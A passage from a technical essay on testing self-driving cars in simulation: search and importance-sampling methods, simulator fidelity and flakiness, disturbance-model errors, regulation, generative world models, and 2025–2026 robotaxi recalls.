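In the earlier example, a throttle and a brake each change four times in 20 seconds, which gives eight numbers. Splitting each number's range into ten parts makes 10⁸ cells. If 1,500 simulations all land in different cells, H = 3.18/8, or about 0.4, although the search has visited only 0.0015% of the cells. The logarithms keep the measure readable in large spaces, but a tester could mistake 0.4 for 40% of the space.

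Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that if a violation exists and the cells are small enough, a search that keeps entering new cells will eventually find one. The proof assumes that the system responds continuously to its inputs and that the violation is robust, meaning that all sufficiently similar inputs also cause one. The first assumption fails whenever an automatic gearbox changes gear, and the second fails when a fault depends on one exact combination of inputs. Even when both assumptions hold, the search might have to visit nearly all of the 10⁸ cells before it finds a violation.

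The measure is more useful for guiding a search than for certifying its results. The team combined it with robustness values to make the search favour regions that were thinly explored or close to failure. This search found a violation in every trial on one difficult requirement for a standard engine-control problem, while random sampling and a widely used optimiser did not.

Near misses can point to unexplored failures too. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee (unrelated to the falsification tool ForeSee) that searches crash-free runs for moments when another road user nearly hit the ego vehicle. It then replays a short segment around each near miss with small changes to that road user. Adding Foresee to the search tool DriveFuzz raised the number of failures found by up to 94%.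 In the comparison with the largest increase, DriveFuzz alone had therefore missed nearly as many failures as it found. The method will still miss any failure that has no near miss close to it.

### Learning from weaker versions

In some systems, each run either passes or fails, which gives a search nothing to guide it toward failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, gets that guidance from earlier, less reliable versions of the same system. One test used a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical final version fell once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to learn much from its falls. Versions from earlier in training fell much more often.

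The team trained a neural network on those earlier runs to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from p(x), simulated only the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this with new draws. In the median case, this took 33 runs instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and five instead of 1,000 for a driving program whose failures were collisions with a wall.

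They also used the predictions for importance sampling. Because the same start can lead to different outcomes, the best proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x). In the humanoid test, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for direct Monte Carlo. This 34-fold saving is much smaller than the saving of about 3,100-fold for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires the network to be roughly right about every kind of start rather than right about just one.

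Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of these estimates as evidence that the method samples every kind of failure. A tolerance of a factor of three is too loose to show that, since an estimate that missed half the failure probability would still pass. They report similar results with other tolerances. Their check of the humanoid estimates against 20 million direct runs is better evidence, but the failure probability from those runs is uncertain by up to 20%, so the check could have missed a kind of failure that adds little to the total.

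The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of weaker versions. This may not hold if late training creates a new weakness. In a simpler search, Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. One humanoid didn't fall from any of these but still fell from others.

One suggestion is to run direct Monte Carlo alongside the guided search and use the Monte Carlo estimate if those runs find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. It would also have revealed the missed failure mode in the worked example.

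### Bounds that allow for missed failures

Another approach is to treat every region not shown to be safe as if it always failed, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* does this by assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. So if a disturbance is safe, any disturbance that is milder in every respect is safe too.

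In the worked example, suppose a tester has seen safe runs at 3.9 and −3.4. Everything between them must then be safe. Counting everything outside as a failure gives a bound of

P(X > 3.9) + P(X < −3.4) = 3.9 × 10⁻⁴,

compared with the true 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester had never gone below −2 on the negative side, the bound would be 2.3%. That is too high to be useful, but it is still correct, and it shows that the tester needs to look further.

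With many disturbances, the boundary of the known safe region is jagged. Arief and colleagues fit a neural network that smooths the boundary without labelling any unproven point as safe. They then find the most likely point in each part of the supposed failure region, centre a normal distribution on each, and use the mixture of these distributions as the proposal. In a car-following test with 15 random accelerations by the car ahead, the smoothed boundary had 42 such points in one case, while the jagged one had 5,644 and gave a much looser bound.

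The guarantee depends on the assumption, and most of the driving programs that Li and colleagues tested failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. For such a program, a safe run doesn't show that milder disturbances are safe, and the bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their car-following test nearly satisfies the assumption but not fully. Their method for finding the most likely points also assumes that the disturbances are normally distributed.

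Dietrich and colleagues' confidence bound holds for a failure region of any shape, provided the runs are independent and p(x) is known. Suppose the tester in the worked example follows their method and draws half of the disturbances from p(x) and half from the normal distribution centred on 4. There is a 31% chance that 10,000 runs would include no failure below −3.5, in which case the estimate would again be about eight times too low. But the 95% confidence bound would be at least 1.7 × 10⁻³, well above the true value.

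Their test of a simulated quadrotor, a small four-propeller aircraft, shows the same protection. The failure region their program learned left out some failures. They drew 85% of the disturbances from p(x), and after a million runs the bound was 0.0138, just above the true failure probability of about 0.0137. A standard bound from direct Monte Carlo was 0.0143, so importance sampling improved the bound only slightly.

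Aiming at the wrong place can even make the bound worse. With 100,000 runs in the worked example, Dietrich and colleagues' bound would typically be about 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for direct Monte Carlo.

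## Do simulated failures and probabilities hold in the real world?

A search result may not hold in the real world because the simulator misrepresents how the system would respond to certain disturbances, or because the disturbance model p(x) assigns those disturbances the wrong probabilities. An engineer looking for faults to repair mainly needs an accurate simulator, but estimating a failure rate also requires an accurate disturbance model.

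Differences between simulated and real behaviour are known as the *reality gap*. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways it misleads testers. A simulator that is less demanding than reality hides real failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, so that engineers look for faults the system doesn't have. The survey covers 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to narrow it. Only 61 of them combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour, and even combining them doesn't establish which discrepancies change whether the system passes a test.

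### Seven cases on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used laser scans and photographs to build a copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator. Baidu's open-source driving program, Apollo 3.5, drove both the simulated car and a real Lincoln.

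In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so the unsafe runs include some very near misses.

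About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose two of these to test on the track, along with three marginal cases and two that were safe by a wide margin. The marginal cases were safe, but their settings were close to those of unsafe ones. A motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. The experiment was small because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs.

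| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
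| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that the simulation marked as unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of marginal and safe cases were safe (93.3%). The simulation was clearly informative, since the cases it marked as unsafe were unsafe on the track about nine times as often as the others. But with only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% is about 24% to 91%, and all eight runs came from two cases.

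These shares also don't give a real failure rate. Roughly 26 simulated cases were unsafe, and if five in eight of them were also unsafe on the track, that would make about 16. If 2% of the other 1,268 cases were unsafe on the track, they would add another 25. The five track runs of clearly safe cases can't rule this out, because five passes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

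Results for the same case could vary widely between runs. In the second marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown timer ran out. To separate such errors from those of the simulator, the team worked out the actual settings of four of the track runs and simulated each run five more times.

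The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues compared the paths using a measure of the largest deviation in space or time. The simulated runs differed from the track runs by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from one another by 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

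A simulated result can also hold on the track for more than one reason. In the first unsafe case, the car collided because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same case, Apollo detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going ahead. Fixing only one of these faults would leave the car unsafe.

### Simulators that disagree

Because track tests are expensive, researchers often check one simulator against another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping program on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator held across simulators. Their method, which runs every road in two simulators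 during the search and favours roads where their results agree, raised the share to 70%.

They treat a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a true defect of the driving program. That is reasonable if each simulator has its own bugs, but simulators can also share a simplification. For example, if none of them models glare from a wet road, all three may give the same wrong result.

Simulators disagree more often about failures than about safe runs. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, low-fidelity simulators with slower, high-fidelity ones. In one test, the fast simulator gave the driving program the true positions of surrounding objects and used simple equations of motion, while the slow one simulated lidar data and detailed physics. Across 592 scenarios, results from the two kinds of simulator matched on whether the driving program failed 78.5% of the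 time for one program and 62.3% for another. Nearly all of these matches were safe runs. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios, and most of the disagreements were failures that appeared only in the high-fidelity simulator.

The SimFusion tool uses these comparisons to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If they probably will, it runs the scenario in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the slow, high-fidelity one. In the same amount of time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the high-fidelity simulator. Much of the gain seems to come from having two simulators, since the tool found only 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between them at random.

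The fast simulator saved time but missed some failures. When the team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, 16% failed for one driving program and 20% failed in one of the tests of the other. Even the failures the team counted as confirmed had occurred only in a high-fidelity simulator, not on a road.

### The same test, a different result

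Some simulated tests are *flaky*, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with identical settings. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky in two widely used simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that flaky tests are common, and showed that they affect the results of randomised searches.

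The variation can come from the physics engine, rounding, the order in which the computer processes events, or message delays between programs, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). The system under test can also cause it. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures found by searching with Apollo were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo did not behave the same way each time.

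Flakiness is a serious problem for adaptive stress testing with seeds, because the tree search depends on the same seeds always producing the same run. It does less harm to importance sampling. A disturbance that causes a crash in half of its runs contributes half as much to the failure rate as one that always causes a crash, so the estimate is still correct on average for that simulator. But the estimate will be wrong for the real car if the randomness comes from the test setup, such as an overloaded computer.

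### Why a search collects simulator errors

A simulator can be accurate in almost every run and still produce mostly false alarms in a search. Suppose the safety margin in a run is how far two cars stay apart, and a negative margin means a collision. The true margin is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. The simulator adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre.

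In ordinary runs, this simulator gives the correct result 99.94% of the time, but only about 40% of its collisions would also be collisions in reality.

This happens because the search selects the runs with the lowest simulated margins. A simulated margin can be low because the situation is dangerous or because the error happens to be negative, and in the most extreme runs both usually contribute. Across all runs the error averages zero, but in runs with a simulated margin of exactly zero it averages −1 metre, so the true margin averages 1 metre. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

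The same errors also cause the simulator to miss real failures. In this example, about 27% of the runs that would end in a collision in the real world pass in the simulator, so a search that reports only simulated failures will not reveal them.

Real simulator errors are probably more harmful than random ones because they tend to occur in particular situations. If a physics engine handles one kind of contact badly, an optimiser that finds this error can produce the same false crash repeatedly. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) interviewed engineers at several companies, who described lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour as hard or costly to reproduce and judged a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test. A crude image of the road may be good enough to test a planner that receives the positions of other cars directly, but not to test a camera.

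False alarms are easier to deal with than false confidence, since a search finds few failures and a tester can rerun them in a better simulator or on a track. Checking for false confidence means rerunning cases that passed, and there are far more of those.

### A small error in the disturbance model

Even if the simulator reproduced every run perfectly, a wrong p(x) would still give a wrong failure rate. In the earlier worked example, a system fails when a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4. The table shows how the failure probability changes with the true standard deviation.

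| True standard deviation | Failure probability | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 times lower |
| 0.9 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 times lower |
| 1.0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 times higher |
| 1.2 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.5 times higher |
| 1.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 120 times higher |

More measurements of the disturbance improve the estimate, while more simulation only brings it closer to the failure rate under the wrong p(x). After 100 measurements, a tester knows the standard deviation to within about 14% at 95% confidence, but the highest plausible failure probability is still more than 100 times the lowest. After 10,000 measurements, the tester knows the failure probability to within about 25%.

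Those figures assume that the disturbance follows a normal distribution. Failures usually come from the tail, where there is the least data to check this. A thousand measurements from a normal distribution would include a value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean only about 3% of the time, so the tester has to extrapolate from ordinary values. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, has 95.1% of its values within 2 standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95.4% for the normal distribution. But it produces values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean about 56 times as often.

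With importance sampling, testing how much such assumptions matter takes little computation. Each weight is p(x)/q(x), so the tester can recalculate the estimate for a different p(x) from the same runs, provided that q still covers the important failures.

A comparison between two systems can also be right even when the individual failure rates are unreliable. Lee and colleagues report that in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS was about 0.02% in one of three sets of encounters and 4.1% in another, almost 200 times as high. Yet ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets. The size of its advantage varied, however, and a comparison could favor the wrong system if the two systems fail in different kinds of encounter and p(x) assigns the wrong probabilities to those kinds.

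### Disturbances that come together

Many disturbance models treat disturbances as independent, which makes the models easier to build and the likelihood easier to calculate. Suppose a car crashes only if its camera and radar both fail, and each fails in one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in one run in a million.

Now suppose that heavy rain affects 1% of runs and that each sensor fails in 5% of those. Failures in dry weather are rare enough that the overall rate for each sensor is still one in 1,000. Both sensors then fail together in about one run in 40,000, 25 times as often as the independent model predicts. A tester who checked each sensor's failure rate separately would find nothing wrong with the model.

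Errors can also persist over time. Suppose a car's distance measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1 metre at each step, and the car crashes if the average error over 20 steps exceeds 1 metre. Independent errors mostly cancel out, so the car crashes in about one run in 260,000. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the car crashes in about one run in 11.

Adaptive stress testing can rank failures wrongly for the same reason. If the steps are independent under p(x), an error that stays in one direction for several seconds has a very low probability, even if a real sensor often produces such errors. The search will then favor other failures that are less likely in reality. Including the previous error in the simulator's state can avoid this, because the probability of the next error can then depend on it. But the tester then has to measure how long errors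 last as well as how large they are.

### Pilots who always obey

The ACAS X tests show that modelling assumptions can distort the failure rate in both directions. The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the results never include a pilot who ignores an advisory or takes eight seconds to respond. Real pilots do not always obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb.

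The noise-free sensors in the tests probably also made ACAS X look better than it would in service. But the model probably made some failures too likely. Before ACAS X tells a pilot to climb or descend, it issues a traffic alert that another aircraft is nearby. The simulator left out the effect of these alerts, so its pilots were more likely than real ones to accelerate suddenly towards an aircraft they should have known about. Lee and colleagues judge such manoeuvres to be even rarer in practice than their model predicts.

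### A noise model as a specification

One way around the problem is to treat p(x) as a requirement rather than a description of reality. In their truck study, Warner and colleagues used their noise model as an upper bound that the truck's perception system has to meet. They did not measure the errors of real sensors, which are expensive to characterise and vary with the hardware. They argue that a sensor within the bound will produce disturbances no larger than the simulated ones, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

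Engineers often divide responsibility this way. One team shows that the planner is safe enough if position errors stay within the specification, and another shows that the sensors meet that specification. Neither team has to know the exact distribution of the errors.

But smaller errors can be more dangerous if they persist from one step to the next. In the 20-step example, suppose the specification allows independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If a sensor's errors have half that standard deviation but a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, the car crashes in about one run in 275, roughly 900 times as often as under the specification. The truck study's noise model treats the steps as independent given the distance to the other vehicle, so its bound would need a limit on persistent errors as well as large ones.

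The argument also assumes that a system that copes with large errors will cope with smaller ones. Li and colleagues found that a similar assumption fails for many driving programs, which passed hard cases but failed easier ones. The approach works for a car's own components but not for the traffic around it, because nobody can write a specification for other drivers.

### What regulators require

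EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a *credibility assessment* when a manufacturer uses simulation as evidence. The assessment covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what skills their users need, and whether the tools suit the system and its operational design domain.

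The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests, identify the parameters that most affect the results, and estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and models. The approval authority audits the documents and can run its own tests.

These rules address both kinds of error, but physical tests can cover only a few cases, most of them safe. The simulator in the example above correctly classified 99.94% of ordinary runs, so it could pass a comparison with such tests even though most of its collisions were false. The comparison would be more informative if it included failures found by search, as Fremont and colleagues' did.

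The UN's forum for vehicle regulations set out the same five properties in its guidelines for validating automated driving. It planned to follow the guidelines with a binding global regulation, scheduled for adoption in June 2026.

China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 肖. In the same article, Sifakis says China's approach of writing rules and testing for compliance may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. In the United States, by contrast, he says manufacturers generally publish their own figures, such as test miles and simulated miles, without clear rules on how to demonstrate safety.

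The United States does not yet have federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said in July that it was speeding up work on the first ones, according to a Streetsblog opinion article. The article argues that the standards should cover situations where the ordinary rules of driving don't apply, such as when a police officer waves traffic through against the signals. It also argues that manufacturers should identify these situations and demonstrate what their vehicles will do in each.

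## Can a simulator contain hazards nobody thought of?

The test car that had trouble with kangaroos shows that a simulator can lack an object, such as a kangaroo, or a detail, such as the way it hops. A programmer can add a kangaroo, but the car's software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground, so a simulated kangaroo that slid along the road would not have exposed the fault. The programmer would have had to know that hopping mattered. Developers are now trying to close both gaps with AI models that supply objects and details without anyone programming them.

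### Worlds learned from video

In an ordinary simulator, programmers specify the shape of every object and the rules for how it moves. A *generative world model* is a neural network that learns these shapes and rules from video. It produces each moment of a scene from the previous moments and the simulated car's actions, so the car can drive through a place that has never existed.

Waymo (2026) introduced such a model, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images as well as lidar data in the format of its own sensors. Waymo reasons that a simulator trained only on a fleet's recordings is limited to what that fleet has encountered. It does not specify which videos Genie 3 was trained on, or which data it used to train the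 lidar output.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- *Driving actions.* The scene responds to what the car does. An engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and see what would have happened if it had gone first.
- *Scene layout.* The engineer can change the road, the traffic lights, or the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- *Language.* A written prompt changes the weather or the time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

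Control over the car's actions matters because a replay of recorded traffic is a poor test. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the other cars in a replay don't react to the car being tested. Some methods reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from recordings, but their images break down when the car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. A world model generates the missing views. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

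Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. An engineer who asks such a model for a kangaroo doesn't need to know that hopping matters. If the model has learned how kangaroos move, the simulated animal will leave the ground and expose the software's mistake. This is an advance over programming everything by hand, because engineers can find the failure without foreseeing it, though they still have to name the object.

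But someone still has to name the object in the prompt. Without a prompt, the model would presumably produce mostly ordinary streets, so the tester would have to wait for rare events, as in direct Monte Carlo, and each run would take much more computing. In principle, a search algorithm could steer the prompts or the model's random numbers towards failures, much as adaptive stress testing steers seeds. Waymo's announcement does not describe such a search.

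### Plausible pictures and correct measurements

A generated scene is a useful test only if the car reacts to it as it would to the real thing. Waymo's published evidence consists of videos and interactive views of lidar points. The announcement contains no measurements of how closely generated lidar data match real data, or of how often the driving system behaves the same way in a generated scene and a real one.

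For ordinary streets, Waymo could check the model by generating lidar data from the camera images of a recorded drive and comparing it with what the lidar actually recorded. But it probably has no lidar recording of a tornado. The model is most valuable for hazards the fleet has never encountered, and Waymo has the least data to check it on those. The EU's credibility assessment would have the same problem, because it relies on comparisons with physical tests.

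A model that has learned mostly from video may simulate floods incorrectly. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so that the lidar receives nothing back, and the model may not reproduce this. A convincing picture of a flooded street also has no definite water depth, which the tester needs to know to decide whether the car should have stopped. In a hand-built simulator, the tester would have set the depth. Waymo mentions only camera and lidar output, although it describes radar as the sensor that sees through heavy rain, fog and dust.

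### Scenarios written by language models

A cheaper way to widen a simulator is to have a language model write scenarios for an ordinary one. In the falsification competition, GLLMPro used GPT-5 to choose inputs to a fixed model. Scenario generation gives the language model more freedom, because it also decides what is on the road. It typically works like this:

1. The tester supplies a short description, or a police report of a real crash.
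2. The language model picks out the road layout, the vehicles and people, the weather, and the order of events.
3. It writes these as a program that the simulator can run.
4. The tester's software checks that the program runs and that the events happen in the right order.
5. A search algorithm varies whatever the description left open, such as speeds and distances.

Crash reports describe real events, so nobody had to imagine them. But the reports rarely give exact speeds and positions, so the values the language model supplies are guesses. They also mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, and a computer may make different ones.

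Without a report, a language model can propose combinations of familiar things. With 200 ingredients, such as a police officer, a lorry, a stop sign or low sun, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, each with many possible timings. Most are pointless, but a language model that has read a lot about traffic could pick out the ones that make sense. However, its suggestions will lean towards hazards that people have already written about. The simulator also needs a model of every object in the scenario, so if the language model suggests a floating sofa, a simulator without a sofa model cannot show it.

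### A failure without a rate

When the ego vehicle crashes in a scene generated from a prompt, engineers can investigate the fault but can't estimate a failure rate. Importance sampling would weight the crash by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the scene in real driving and q(x) is the probability of generating it. Nobody knows p(x) for the scene, and the prompt doesn't specify either probability.

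Suppose a car drives into the water in 30 of 100 generated floods. Its failure rate per mile is

(flooded roads met per mile) × (share of those meetings that end in failure).

If the 30% failure rate on flooded roads is right, a car that encounters a flooded road once every million miles will fail on one about once every 3.3 million miles, and a car that encounters one every 100 million miles will fail about once every 333 million. The tester can't use the simulator to find out how often cars encounter flooded roads, but might be able to estimate it from weather and road records.

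The 30% may also be wrong. Suppose half of the generated floods are deep, and the car fails in 60% of the deep ones and in none of the shallow ones. If only one real flood in 20 is deep, the true failure rate is 3%. The tester could correct for this by grouping the scenes by depth and weighting each group by how common it is in reality. That requires data on real floods and an estimate of the depth in each generated one.

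Some generative models can calculate how probable their own output is, but this doesn't help much in estimating how often a hazard occurs on real roads. The probability is based on the model's training videos, and people film tornadoes and lions far more often than wet leaves on a lane marking.

### Four recalls

Robotaxi recalls provide some evidence about which hazards simulators miss. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are the companies' own accounts, but they include a chronology of how the problem came to light. Four of them concern unusual road situations:

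| Hazard | Company | Vehicles recalled | Company decided on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Waymo | 3,067 | 2 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | Waymo | 3,791 | 24 April 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | Waymo | 3,871 | 8 June 2026 |
| Smoke at a fire scene | Zoox (Amazon) | 105 | 7 July 2026 |

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

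Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. People outside the company also found cases. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. An incident in Atlanta led the Austin school district to review recordings from its own buses, and it found 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) notes that the district asked the company to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school.

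School buses were a foreseen hazard. Waymo had written software to handle them, and the fault arose when a change to one part of that software affected another. Simulating school bus stops for every release could have exposed the fault if the simulations reproduced the conditions that triggered the false calculation. The recall report doesn't show whether Waymo ran such tests before the August release. Waymo did validate the repair before sending it to the fleet, so it had some way of testing the behaviour by November.

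On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather that same day, and was still working on a permanent repair in early May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

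Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates Waymo's announcement of its world model, with the flooded cul-de-sac, to 6 February, so Waymo could generate pictures of a flood ten weeks before its car drove into one. The demonstration shows that the model could produce a flooded street, but not that Waymo had tested its driving software there, and a cul-de-sac is very different from a 40 mph road.

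The report shows that the car recognised the danger but responded wrongly, so finding the failure did not require realistic images of water. A tester could have marked a patch of road as flooded in a crude simulator, passed that information directly to the planning software, and checked whether the car stopped. Waymo also describes its new restrictions as "additional", which suggests it had already limited driving in some conditions with a risk of flooding.

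One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this happened because the cars did not always recognise construction zones and their software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

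Any developer would expect cones, signs and roadworks, and an ordinary simulator can contain all three. As with the school buses, part of the trouble was a conflict between two sensible aims. The 13 events happened on only three dates. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one unusual set of roadworks can cause several cars in a row to fail. Statistical methods that treat each trip as independent, including the rule of three, would therefore overstate how much evidence a fleet's miles provide about such a hazard.

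On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas (Quartz, 2026) drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote worker guided it back out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the repair as an improvement to an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so Zoox had foreseen smoke too. Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind. The week before Zoox announced the recall, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

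### Familiar hazards in new combinations

In all four cases, the companies learned of the problem from events on public roads. But none of the hazards resembles the kangaroo. A simulator could have contained each of them, and the developers had already written software for at least three. This weakens the idea that deployed cars fail mainly because of things nobody imagined. It also gives some support to searching simulators, because algorithms are good at trying combinations of known elements.

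A clearer and more recent example is Waymo's November 2026 recall of its cars over their response to police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the collision behind it. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had not kept applying the instruction to stop while it could not see the officer.

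A simulator with an officer, hand signals and crossing traffic could produce that sequence even though an engineer might never think of it, and a search that varied the timing of the crossing traffic might well find it. The tester would have to define the failure as moving without permission, because a search for collisions would find the sequence only if another vehicle also arrived at the right moment.

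Recalls are a biased sample of hazards, though, because regulators notice problems that recur, such as a kind of roadworks that can trap car after car. If there are as many kinds of rare hazard as Koopman believes, each of the strangest may happen only once, and a company may deal with it without a recall. The categories are also broad. "Construction zone" covers thousands of layouts, and a developer who has foreseen the category may still have missed the layout that causes a failure.

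The construction zones show that a company can know about a hazard and still fail to prevent it. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed work area, near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo counted 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, including three after it restricted freeway driving on 6 November. By then Waymo had known of the hazard for more than six months, and it had a world model that could change road layouts on request.

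### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall record is good. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, and the company says they have far fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. According to Streetsblog, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

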